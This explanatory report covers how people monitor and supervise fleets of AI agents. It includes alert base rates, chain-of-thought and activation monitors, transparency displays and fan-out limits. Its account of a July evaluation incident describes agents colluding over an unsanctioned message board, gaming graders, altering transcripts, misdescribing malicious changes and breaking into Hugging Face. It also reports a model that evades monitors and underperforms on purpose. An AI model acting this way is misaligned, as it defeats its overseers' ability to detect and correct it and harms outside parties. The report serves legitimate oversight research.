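Harmful runs are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. In a made-up example, a large company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, so each day it flags 9 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones.

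| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a day | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| The monitor raises no alert | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, or about one in 112. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. This estimate doesn't account for reviewers reading less carefully as they tire.

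Catching all ten harmful runs instead of nine would leave the reviewers' workload almost unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would leave them with about 109 alerts and nine hours of work. Having a stronger model check the alerts first can have a similar effect, even with the false-alarm rate still at 1 percent. If that model keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and clears 95 percent of the false ones, about 58 alerts remain, eight of them real, and reviewing them takes about five hours. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but they may well make the same one if both read the same misleading transcript.

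The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many runs are harmful that day. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 runs are harmful. The same monitor now raises about 1,890 alerts, of which 900, or almost half, are real. A sudden rise in the number of alerts can therefore be more informative than any single alert, but only when the problem is large. If the fourteen repair agents were doing harm, they would add about 13 alerts to the usual thousand, which is less than the total varies from day to day by chance.

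An older system for monitoring teams seems to have done much better. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software that helped army commanders follow hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots. In the busiest 90 minutes of a detailed military simulation used to test the software, more than 45,000 events occurred, and about 13,000 of them reached the part of the software that compares events with the plan. The battalion commander's copy issued 73 alerts in that time, or about one every 74 seconds. The developers and their military experts judged that the software had covered every important situation. They considered more than 90 percent of the alerts worth issuing, including all of the most urgent ones.

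Roughly nine in ten of the commander's alerts were useful, compared with nine in 1,009 in the invented example. They differ partly because a commander wants to know that a platoon is a kilometre off its route even if no harm follows, whereas the invented example counts an alert as real only if the run was harmful. Threats are also common in a simulated battle. If one run in ten were harmful in the invented example, instead of far fewer, about nine in ten of that monitor's alerts would be right too.

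The army software also had a better standard for comparison. It compared the positions of friendly units, obtained from satellite navigation, with a plan for where each unit should be and when. An agent's task, such as repairing a failing test, does not specify which files the agent should open or in what order. Companies could make monitoring easier by having agents submit a plan before they start, although agents often have good reasons to depart from one.

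The judgement of the alerts is less reliable than the counts. It covers one scenario, people who built the software helped make it, and Wilkins and his co-authors call it subjective. They contrast their result with a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 percent of alarms were false, which is still much better than the 99 percent in the invented example.

The method Wilkins and colleagues used to choose alerts may be more useful to fleet operators than the score. They distinguish the value of information, which is how much it helps someone make a decision, from the value of an alert, which also accounts for how disruptive the interruption would be. News that an agent has stalled may be useful but still not justify an alert while the operator is dealing with a failed server. An alert can also be valuable when the operator already has the information. If she learned an hour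 ago that agent 371 is not allowed to touch this month's bills, she may need a reminder just before it reaches them.

The software used rules and thresholds to sort alerts into four levels of priority, because calculating these values exactly would have required a list of every possible decision and its consequences, which nobody could make. By default, it ignored a delay of less than 30 seconds. After warning that one friendly unit might fire on another, it did not repeat the warning about the same unit for 120 seconds. It combined related alerts about several small units into one alert about the larger unit they belonged to. It assumed that a commander remembered an alert for 12 minutes, after which the old alert no longer counted as a reason to hold back a new one.

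That last rule is a simple model of the operator's awareness, and it can be wrong, because the commander may not have read every alert that appeared on the screen. The software also had instructions to report some information that broke no rule, because the commander might know something that made it important. The evening shift's operator might likewise want to hear about any large exchange of files between agents, whether or not a monitor flags it as suspicious.

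### Evidence of an agent's purpose

Judging many alerts requires knowing the agent's purpose, which network logs do not show. If agent 212 uploads a large file, its chain of thought may show whether it is publishing its repair or copying the customer database. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The July incident supports this, because some of the models involved tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, yet OpenAI found that they were "highly explicit" about it in their written reasoning.

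The chain of thought can lead a monitor to raise false alarms or miss real problems. An agent may consider deleting a database and then decide against it, and a monitor that reacts to the first half of the thought will raise a false alarm. More seriously, a model can leave things out. It may do an easy task without writing any reasoning, or write reasoning that sounds harmless. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop writing about it but keep cheating, so developers who rely on the chain of thought try not to grade it during training.

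A monitor can also use the model's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The probe then scores each step while an agent runs. This takes little extra computing because the model produces the activations anyway, and the probe can respond to something the model never writes down.

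A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researchers intended. If the deceptive examples all mention passwords, the probe may flag agent 212 for repairing the login page. A probe trained on short conversations may also fail on a run that lasts several hours, and a new model needs a new probe. Even a reliable "deception" score does not show who the agent is deceiving or about what. Companies that rent a model from a supplier usually can't see its activations, so they depend on the supplier to run the probes.

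The chain of thought has recently become weaker evidence of what an agent is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

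OpenAI tests how well models can control their written reasoning by asking them to write it in a particular way and measuring how often they succeed. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), quotes the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or roughly 550 to 950 words. Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had concluded in an earlier paper that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

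How much this matters to an operator depends on what her monitor reads. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. In practice, it uses monitors that read both. According to the essay, monitors that read only actions work better on Astra than on earlier models. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI says that monitors that read both still work reliably. However, The Stack quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Full context means reasoning and actions together. Both statements can be true if the monitors have become worse but still catch most of what OpenAI tests them on.

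OpenAI's testers gave Astra a mathematics problem to solve secretly while it worked on something else. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that saw everything always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* makes two objections. First, the monitor was told to look for secret mathematics, which made its job easier. Second, written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. For example, an agent planning to copy a database could openly work out when the nightly backup runs, and this would look like ordinary preparation. The second objection is more serious because it applies even if OpenAI is right that Astra cannot write in code.

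The amount Astra can do without written reasoning has also grown. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on mathematics. According to the essay, Astra could solve problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes expected from the general trend. The institute warns that the figure may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also ran out of time to test how well Astra evades monitors when it works as an agent.

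OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to greater intelligence, but *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that it is too large for that to explain alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which keeps part of its reasoning out of natural language, though OpenAI's researchers say they limited its use. Operators would be better off if the essay is right, because OpenAI could remove a specific cause, whereas every developer is trying to make its models more intelligent.

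Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned, and tests based only on its actions support this. But a 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

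Incriminating reasoning is still strong evidence of harm, but innocent-looking reasoning has become weaker evidence that a run is harmless. Suppose the chain of thought shows the harm in 80 percent of harmful runs and almost never suggests harm in harmless ones. An innocent-looking chain of thought then makes harm about five times less likely. If it shows the harm in only 30 percent of harmful runs, an innocent-looking one makes harm only about 1.4 times less likely, and the operator has to look at what the agent did.

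According to The Stack, Korbak wrote on X that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". The system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI was investigating in September, and the system OpenAI described on 29 October includes activation monitoring.

### Testing monitors on past incidents

After the July incident, OpenAI tested whether its existing tools would have detected it. One of these tools is the auto-review mode in Codex, its coding agent. When an agent attempts a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model reviews the call first and either blocks it or asks the user. The agents in the July evaluations ran without this mode. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The company also says its current chain-of-thought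 monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The auto-review result is good evidence that the dangerous actions were recognisable. The reviewer flagged most of them in every run, and it needs to flag only one early enough for someone to act. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many actions the reviewer missed.

Every run in the test was also known to be bad, so the test cannot measure how often the reviewer flags harmless work. A reviewer that flagged every action would have got a perfect score. In the invented example of 100,000 runs, this test would measure the 90 percent of bad runs caught but not the 1 percent of harmless runs flagged, which produces the 84 hours of review.

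The test is also weak evidence about incidents that look different. OpenAI's staff had studied these runs closely, and according to the report, hindsight improved their ability to find this kind of behaviour. Auto-review might miss the early signs of even a similar incident, because it examines only calls that need elevated permissions. The agents first passed messages through the shared server with credentials that OpenAI had given them, so those calls may not have needed elevated permissions.

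A replay also leaves out how the agents and the staff would have reacted. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent may try something else, but the recorded run shows only what the agent did when nothing blocked it. The staff might also have dismissed the alert, as the on-call staff did in June when they advised that the evaluation could continue.

A stronger test would hide a few runs from past incidents among many thousands of ordinary ones and give the resulting alerts to reviewers who do not know which are which. It would measure missed cases, false alarms, and whether the reviewers understand what they are looking at. To test the monitor on something new, the company could add incidents that happened after the developers finished building it.

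## Anticipating what the agents will do next

Projection, the third of Endsley's levels, gives an operator time to act before an agent does. If the operator on the evening shift learns at 8:30 that agent 371 will reach this month's bills in ten minutes, she can call the manager who approved the job. If she doesn't find out until 8:50, she has to work out which bills have already changed.

An air traffic controller can project an aircraft's position mostly from geometry, because an aircraft on a known heading can reach only so many places in five minutes. Agents have no heading, so the operator has to ask what one agent will do next, how often agents of that kind misbehave, and how behaviour spreads through the fleet, and needs different evidence to answer each question. Even if each of the fourteen repair agents that read one another's test reports accurately stated its next step, the operator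 still wouldn't know whether there would be fourteen of them or a hundred by midnight.

### What one agent will do next

The most direct method is to have the agent display its plan. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what the display should contain. They were writing for the US Army about robots and planning software. In their model, an agent is transparent if its interface helps the operator understand its intentions, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, shown here with an invented display for agent 371:

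- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, its goals and what it proposes to do. Agent 371 has moved all the older records and will start on this month's bills at 8:40.
- **Level 2** covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. It includes this month's bills because the job description says "all billing records".
- **Level 3** covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and what it is unsure of. It expects to finish by 9:10, but does not know whether other agents are still using these bills.

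The levels of transparency that Chen and her colleagues describe need not build on one another as Endsley's levels of situation awareness do. For example, an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. Chen and her colleagues also do not expect transparency always to increase trust. The aim is for the operator to trust the agent as much as its reliability justifies, so a good display of an unreliable agent should reduce the operator's trust in it.

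In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested displays of this kind on people who played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The basic version showed only the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

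The table uses this experiment's results from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017). The percentages for the basic display are calculated from the gains it reports, and the last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the ratio of five correct recommendations to three wrong ones.

| Display | Accepted a correct first choice | Rejected a wrong first choice | Right decisions overall |
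|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every first choice would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, so the basic display helped only a little. Showing the reasoning improved both kinds of decision. Adding the uncertainty mainly helped people reject wrong plans, probably because it showed them what to check. Neither addition slowed participants or increased their workload. Even with the fullest display, they followed about one wrong recommendation in five.

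The four other studies Bhaskara reviews have less consistent results. Only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness, in people monitoring a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. Scores for comprehension and projection were highest when the display included predicted outcomes, but a version that also showed uncertainty did no better than the simpler displays. In a study by Wright and colleagues, people guiding a convoy accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the agent's reasoning. This benefit disappeared when the display also showed the time of the report behind each suggestion. It seems sensible to show operators the agent's reasoning by default and to test any additional information on the actual job.

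Unlike a fleet operator, Mercado's participants could also rely on the information behind their display, which was always accurate. The planning software could miss something, but it displayed what it had calculated. A language model writes its plan as text and then generates its actions one at a time, with no guarantee that they will match the plan.

In the July incident, some agents did what they had announced and others changed their minds. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from agents that used an unsanctioned message board during OpenAI's evaluations. One agent posted a countdown before replacing a missing shared file, waited for objections and then replaced it. Another, called 49903, proposed a way to learn how the automated scorer worked, and several others tried it. Agent 49903 prepared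 a more ambitious version, but decided the risk to its task was too great and deleted it minutes before submitting.

An agent's expectations can help an operator predict its behaviour even when they are wrong. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the belief led the agents to spend days looking for ways to alter their transcripts. An operator who read about the belief in their reasoning could have predicted this, even knowing that the belief was false.

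What an agent writes for others may deserve less trust than what it writes for itself. METR describes an agent that submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. But the agents' written reasoning was generally open about what they were doing, though this may be less true of newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

A language model's stated plan is evidence about its next action, but weaker evidence than the displays in Mercado's experiment. A company can measure how reliable these plans are by logging each one and comparing it with what the agent then does. If agents carry out 95 percent of their plans to edit code but only 70 percent of their plans to stop and ask permission, the operator knows to check the second kind. But most plans are harmless, so these rates may overstate how reliable a plan is when an agent intends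 harm and has more reason to misstate it. The record of actions may also be false. METR found tool calls that the agents had deliberately misrepresented in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small tests.

### How often agents of a kind misbehave

An operator who knows nothing about an agent's plans can still use a base rate, the share of similar past runs that went wrong, but it is hard to decide which runs are similar. The July evaluations used ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during such a test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A company that estimated the risk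 of its own tests from customers' use of the same model could therefore have underestimated it a hundredfold.

The task made a large difference too. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark. These were 22 percent of the tasks, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

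(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This probably happened because agents with no legitimate way to finish kept searching until they found an illegitimate one. The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its task was impossible before it asked other agents for help.

However, an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym also estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, but only 22 percent are unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models have solved some of the impossible tasks in an unintended way. If they have, a list of unsolved tasks would leave out some of the tasks most likely to encourage cheating.

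The sign also identifies a group to watch, not the individual agents that will misbehave. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 70 percent of those 4,400 would not have used it.

Reasoning effort was another sign, as OpenAI found that participation in the message board rose with it. OpenAI had given the agents different limits on how much reasoning they could write, some far above what customers can buy, to measure the most the models could do. More reasoning gives an agent more chances to look for another way to finish its task. It also keeps the agent running longer, so it is more likely to come across a board that others have started. If the second explanation accounts for most of the effect, high limits would be much less risky for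 agents that have no way to find one another.

An operator can use the two signs together to rank runs, before they start, by how closely to watch them. A repair agent with a two-day limit and a fault that no earlier agent has fixed deserves closer attention than one with a twenty-minute limit and a routine fault. The operator could also reduce the risk by letting the agent report that it cannot finish, and by making sure that this counts as an acceptable result.

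A model's base rates can change during training. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. It found that the model had probed its surroundings outside the task increasingly often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Someone watching only the overall rate of unauthorised communication with other agents would have missed a change, because that rate stayed roughly level while the more serious kind, such as sharing data it should not have shared, rose sharply.

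### How behaviour spreads through a fleet

A base rate is usually a forecast about separate agents. If each of 250 repair agents has a 1 in 250 chance per hour of starting to read other agents' reports, the operator expects about one more agent to start each hour. Suppose instead that each agent that does this leaves something useful behind, which draws in one more agent an hour. If *n* agents have already started, the number that start in the next hour is then:

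(1 + *n*) × (250 − *n*) ÷ 250

The 1 stands for the agent that starts on its own, and the *n* stands for the agents that others draw in. The fraction reduces the total as fewer agents remain to join. Without the *n* in the first bracket, the formula describes independent agents.

| Hours | Agents involved if independent | Agents involved if the behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
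| 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 56 |
| 8 | 8 | 161 |
| 10 | 10 | 246 |

After two hours, nobody could tell the two cases apart. An operator who sees 14 agents involved after four hours and assumes a steady pace will expect 28 after eight hours. If the behaviour is spreading as in the table, there will be about 160 by then.

The message board in July also started small. METR counted 53 agents that had posted within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. An operator who extended the pace of the first three hours would have expected 105 agents after six, and one who assumed that the number would keep doubling as fast would have expected about 2,800. Both forecasts would have been too high, probably because most of the agents that could find the board at that point had already found it. Numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more agents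 on 10 and 11 July. An operator therefore could not have predicted the exact curve without knowing how many agents could reach the board and when the next batch would start.

The attack on Hugging Face shows more clearly that the agents didn't decide independently, because one agent's discovery changed what nearly all the others did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, participation rose to over 90 percent, although some agents may have taken part only briefly. If each agent had decided independently, with a 20 percent chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, and almost never more than 135, but at least 480 did.

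That 90 percent applies to agents already on the board. It would be far too high for the whole evaluation, because only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack. To predict how many agents will join, an operator may find the number that can read a shared message more useful than the size of the fleet.

Agents can also behave alike without communicating, because they run on the same model and face the same problem. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used one internal OpenAI model. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Personal mailboxes, where agents could leave messages for one another, also seem to have been invented twice. The first mailbox, on 9 July, received no messages. Another agent came up with the idea about five hours later, and this time it caught on.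 METR did, however, trace one agent that inspected a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and copied the pattern. Isolating agents would prevent such copying, but not the separate inventions.

A few agents had far more influence than the rest. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10 percent of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell. This suggests that finding the coordinators would help an operator predict what the other agents will do. The evidence is limited, though, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the agents' tasks.

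Behaviour can also outlast the agents that began it. OpenAI replaced the shared server on 6 July, which erased the messages on it, but agents were passing notes again two days later. The model behind most of the activity had gone through training while an earlier board existed, so deleting the messages did not remove the behaviour. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the new board and adopted a message-signing method the earlier group had developed. An operator who stops a group of agents therefore has to find out what they left behind and what the next group has already learned.

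Companies can measure some of this before they launch a fleet. In a simulation, they could plant a note in which a made-up agent asks for improper help, then count how many agents act on it and how many pass it on. If each agent that acts on the note leads, on average, more than one other agent to do the same, the behaviour will spread. OpenAI says it is expanding its evaluations of how agents interact and training agents to resist messages from unverified channels.

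### Which warning signs people could have read in advance

OpenAI had some of the evidence before the July evaluations began. Staff set the reasoning limits themselves, and they could have counted the unsolved tasks from earlier results, assuming that most of the attempts OpenAI later reviewed took place before July. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task had left a note asking other agents to upload it, and staff saw message-board activity later that month and again in June. This evidence supported a forecast that agents with impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service would try to contact one another.

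More signs appeared on the board. On 8 July agents asked for evaluation material that Hugging Face hosted, and the next morning one asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. This second request came nearly two days before an agent first read files from a Hugging Face server. Anyone who understood it could have predicted an attempt to get in. But it was one of tens of thousands of messages, many in a shorthand that METR's investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

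OpenAI recognised other signs only afterwards. It could calculate that 93 percent of the discussed tasks were unsolved, or that participation rose with reasoning effort, only once there were many agents on the board to study. The records of rising misbehaviour in training already existed, but OpenAI measured the trend in a later review, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is fair for the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody could have known in June which agent would find a way in or when. It is less convincing for the message board, which agents had already built at least once. It is also unclear how many harmless evaluations combined hard tasks, long runs and a shared service. If there were many, stopping them all would have disrupted a lot of harmless work, and closer monitoring would have been more proportionate.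 By 10 July, when working credentials were on the board, an operator who could read it had reason to predict more specifically that if any agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others would probably follow.

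## How many agents one person can follow, and for how long

An operator who divided an eight-hour shift equally among 400 agents could give each one 72 seconds. Whether that is enough depends on how long an agent can work well on its own and how much of the operator's time it needs when it can't. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined these two quantities in a simple formula that gives a rough upper limit on how many similar robots one person can control. Later experiments show several reasons why real operators fall short of that limit.

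### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to one agent before leaving it alone again. Fan-out is the number of agents or robots one person can supervise effectively.

Suppose each repair agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the operator's time, perhaps because it has to know which of two versions of a file is correct. Each agent takes up 4 minutes in every 24, or a sixth of her time, so she can supervise six of them by helping each in turn:

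Fan-out = (20 + 4) ÷ 4 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6

In general, fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) is neglect time (how long an agent can work alone) divided by interaction time (how long the person spends helping it each time), plus one. The added one is the agent the person is helping while the others work alone. If each agent needs 4 minutes of help at a time, one person can supervise 400 agents only if each can work alone for more than 26 hours. If each needs only 30 seconds, it has to work alone for about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

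*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below a minimum that the researchers choose. If they choose a lower minimum, the same robot has a longer neglect time, and on paper one person can supervise more robots. Slowing the robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, but it also takes longer to finish the job.

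Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, which a log of mouse clicks doesn't record. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, then calculate the interaction time from those. If agents stay active for 24 minutes after each instruction and an operator keeps six of them going, she must be spending about 4 minutes on each.

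The basic formula overestimates how many agents one person can follow. In the example, an operator with six agents is busy every minute of the shift, yet several studies found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. With a 70 percent limit, she could follow only four agents. False alarms also reduce the number, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the basic formula ignores them. If each agent raises one false alarm per cycle and the operator needs 2 minutes to dismiss it, each agent takes up 6 minutes in every 24, so she could follow only four even without the 70 percent limit.

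### Waiting for the operator

An agent that needs help may have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify three kinds of waiting:

- An agent waits in a queue while the operator helps another one.
- An agent waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not know that it needs her.
- An agent waits during the interaction itself, while she works out what is wrong and what to do. This wait is already part of the interaction time.

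They add the first two to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agents in the example wait 4 minutes on average, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (20 ÷ 8 + 1), so the operator can supervise at most three agents.

This calculation treats every minute an agent waits as a minute of the operator's work. That is reasonable when she has missed the problem and is doing nothing. It seems to overcount when agents are queuing, because she spends that time helping another agent, whose interaction time the formula already counts. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

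In an experiment to measure the waits, twelve people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned missions, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, the next showed it as a coloured timeline, and another also recommended ways to relieve busy periods. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

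Lost awareness caused 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the calculated fan-out in the harder session by 36 percent with the most automated version of the software, which left operators with the least to do, and by up to 67 percent with the other versions.

People whose software recommended schedule changes had particular trouble. They focused on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and problems piled up in long queues. A fleet operator could lose track of her agents in the same way if a tool keeps suggesting how to redistribute their work.

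The size of the loss is uncertain because only three people used each version and because Cummings and Mitchell inferred lost awareness from inactivity. They recorded it when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, though she might have been thinking. Every participant supervised exactly four drones, so the researchers calculated the limits instead of adding drones until people failed. Queues would be longer with more drones, so an operator's waiting time with four agents would probably be too low an estimate for forty.

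### Independent and dependent work

The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by how the demand on the operator grows as robots are added. They borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows with the size of its input.

| Demand on the operator | Robots | Agent fleet (invented) |
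|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Mark one area on a map for any number of robots to search | Block all agents from the billing database with one rule |
| In proportion to their number, O(n) | Check what each robot has found | Review each repair agent's finished code |
| Faster than their number, O(>n) | Keep two robots pushing a box in a straight line | Settle conflicts among agents that edit the same files |

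Pushing a box with two robots is difficult because correcting one robot creates work with the other. When the first pushes its corner too far, the operator has to move the second to straighten the box and then return to the first. Among software agents that edit the same files, any pair could conflict. Fourteen agents form 91 pairs, and 28 agents form 378. Most pairs may never conflict, but doubling the number of agents can create about four times as many conflicts.

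Demand on a person can stay constant as a fleet grows to 400 agents only if the agents coordinate themselves, and such groups are hard to redirect. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people steered simulated robot swarms to gather information. People did worse than a program written for the task in open spaces, but those who could select groups of robots did better than the program in cluttered ones. A single rule for the whole fleet may similarly work well until the agents' circumstances differ.

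Where demand grows in proportion to the number of agents, the operator is like a clerk serving a queue, and the order in which she takes requests affects how long agents wait. Suppose three agents ask for help at once with problems that will take 1, 3 and 10 minutes to fix. If she takes the shortest first, they wait 0, 1 and 4 minutes, an average of less than 2 minutes, compared with nearly 8 if she takes the longest first.

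Sycara and Lewis compared three displays for people controlling search-and-rescue robots that reported their own faults. One display showed only the oldest request, another showed the shortest job, and a third showed every request and let people choose. People who saw only the oldest request marked more false victims than the other two groups. They also seemed to recover fewer robots and mark victims more slowly, although those differences fell just short of statistical significance. However, people who saw every request missed more victims than the other two groups.

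Taking the shortest job first reduces the average wait but doesn't account for how much is lost during each wait. A robot that has rolled over contributes nothing until someone rights it, while one that keeps exploring familiar ground is still somewhat useful. On the evening shift, a repair agent waiting for a password does little harm, so if agent 371 is overwriting this month's bills, the operator should deal with agent 371 first, even if that takes her 10 minutes and the password takes one.

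### Experiments with 4, 8, 12 and 24 robots

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Some participants did the full job, steering the robots and looking through their cameras for victims. Others only explored, and others only searched for victims while the robots followed routes chosen in advance.

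People with the full job did better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Their workload rose with each increase in the number of robots, and performance per robot fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that a person can directly control at most about eight to twelve robots. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) reports the same pattern.

*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) examined which part of the job limited how many robots one person could handle. With twelve robots, people who did the whole job found half as many victims as people who only searched, but explored about as well as people who only explored. This suggests that steering was taking up their attention. The three papers come from one research group and describe very similar experiments, so they are weaker evidence than three independent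 studies would be.

One remedy is to let the robots steer themselves. Wang, Lewis and Chien tested this in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* with thirty pairs of people, each pair sharing 24 robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs set the robots' routes by hand, and on average they left more than four robots without any instructions. The other pairs, whose robots planned their own routes, found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for the pairs that steered by hand, a difference of more than a standard deviation.

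However, the pairs with self-steering robots also overlooked victims more often. About 70 times per session, a victim left a camera's view unmarked, compared with 43 for the pairs that steered by hand. Once they had selected a robot, they also took nearly 70 percent longer to mark a victim, perhaps because they had not sent the robot there and had to work out where it was. The self-steering robots covered about 14 percent more ground, which seems too little to explain 62 percent more misses. But they also moved almost constantly, so their cameras may have passed the same victims several times. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) likewise found in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that automatic route planning improved performance and may have weakened situation awareness.

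Fleet operators are in a similar position to the people whose robots steered themselves. Language-model agents choose their own steps, so one person can oversee far more of them than she could direct, but she knows less about each agent when she intervenes than if she had been directing it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only watch automation lose awareness and recover more slowly from failures, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

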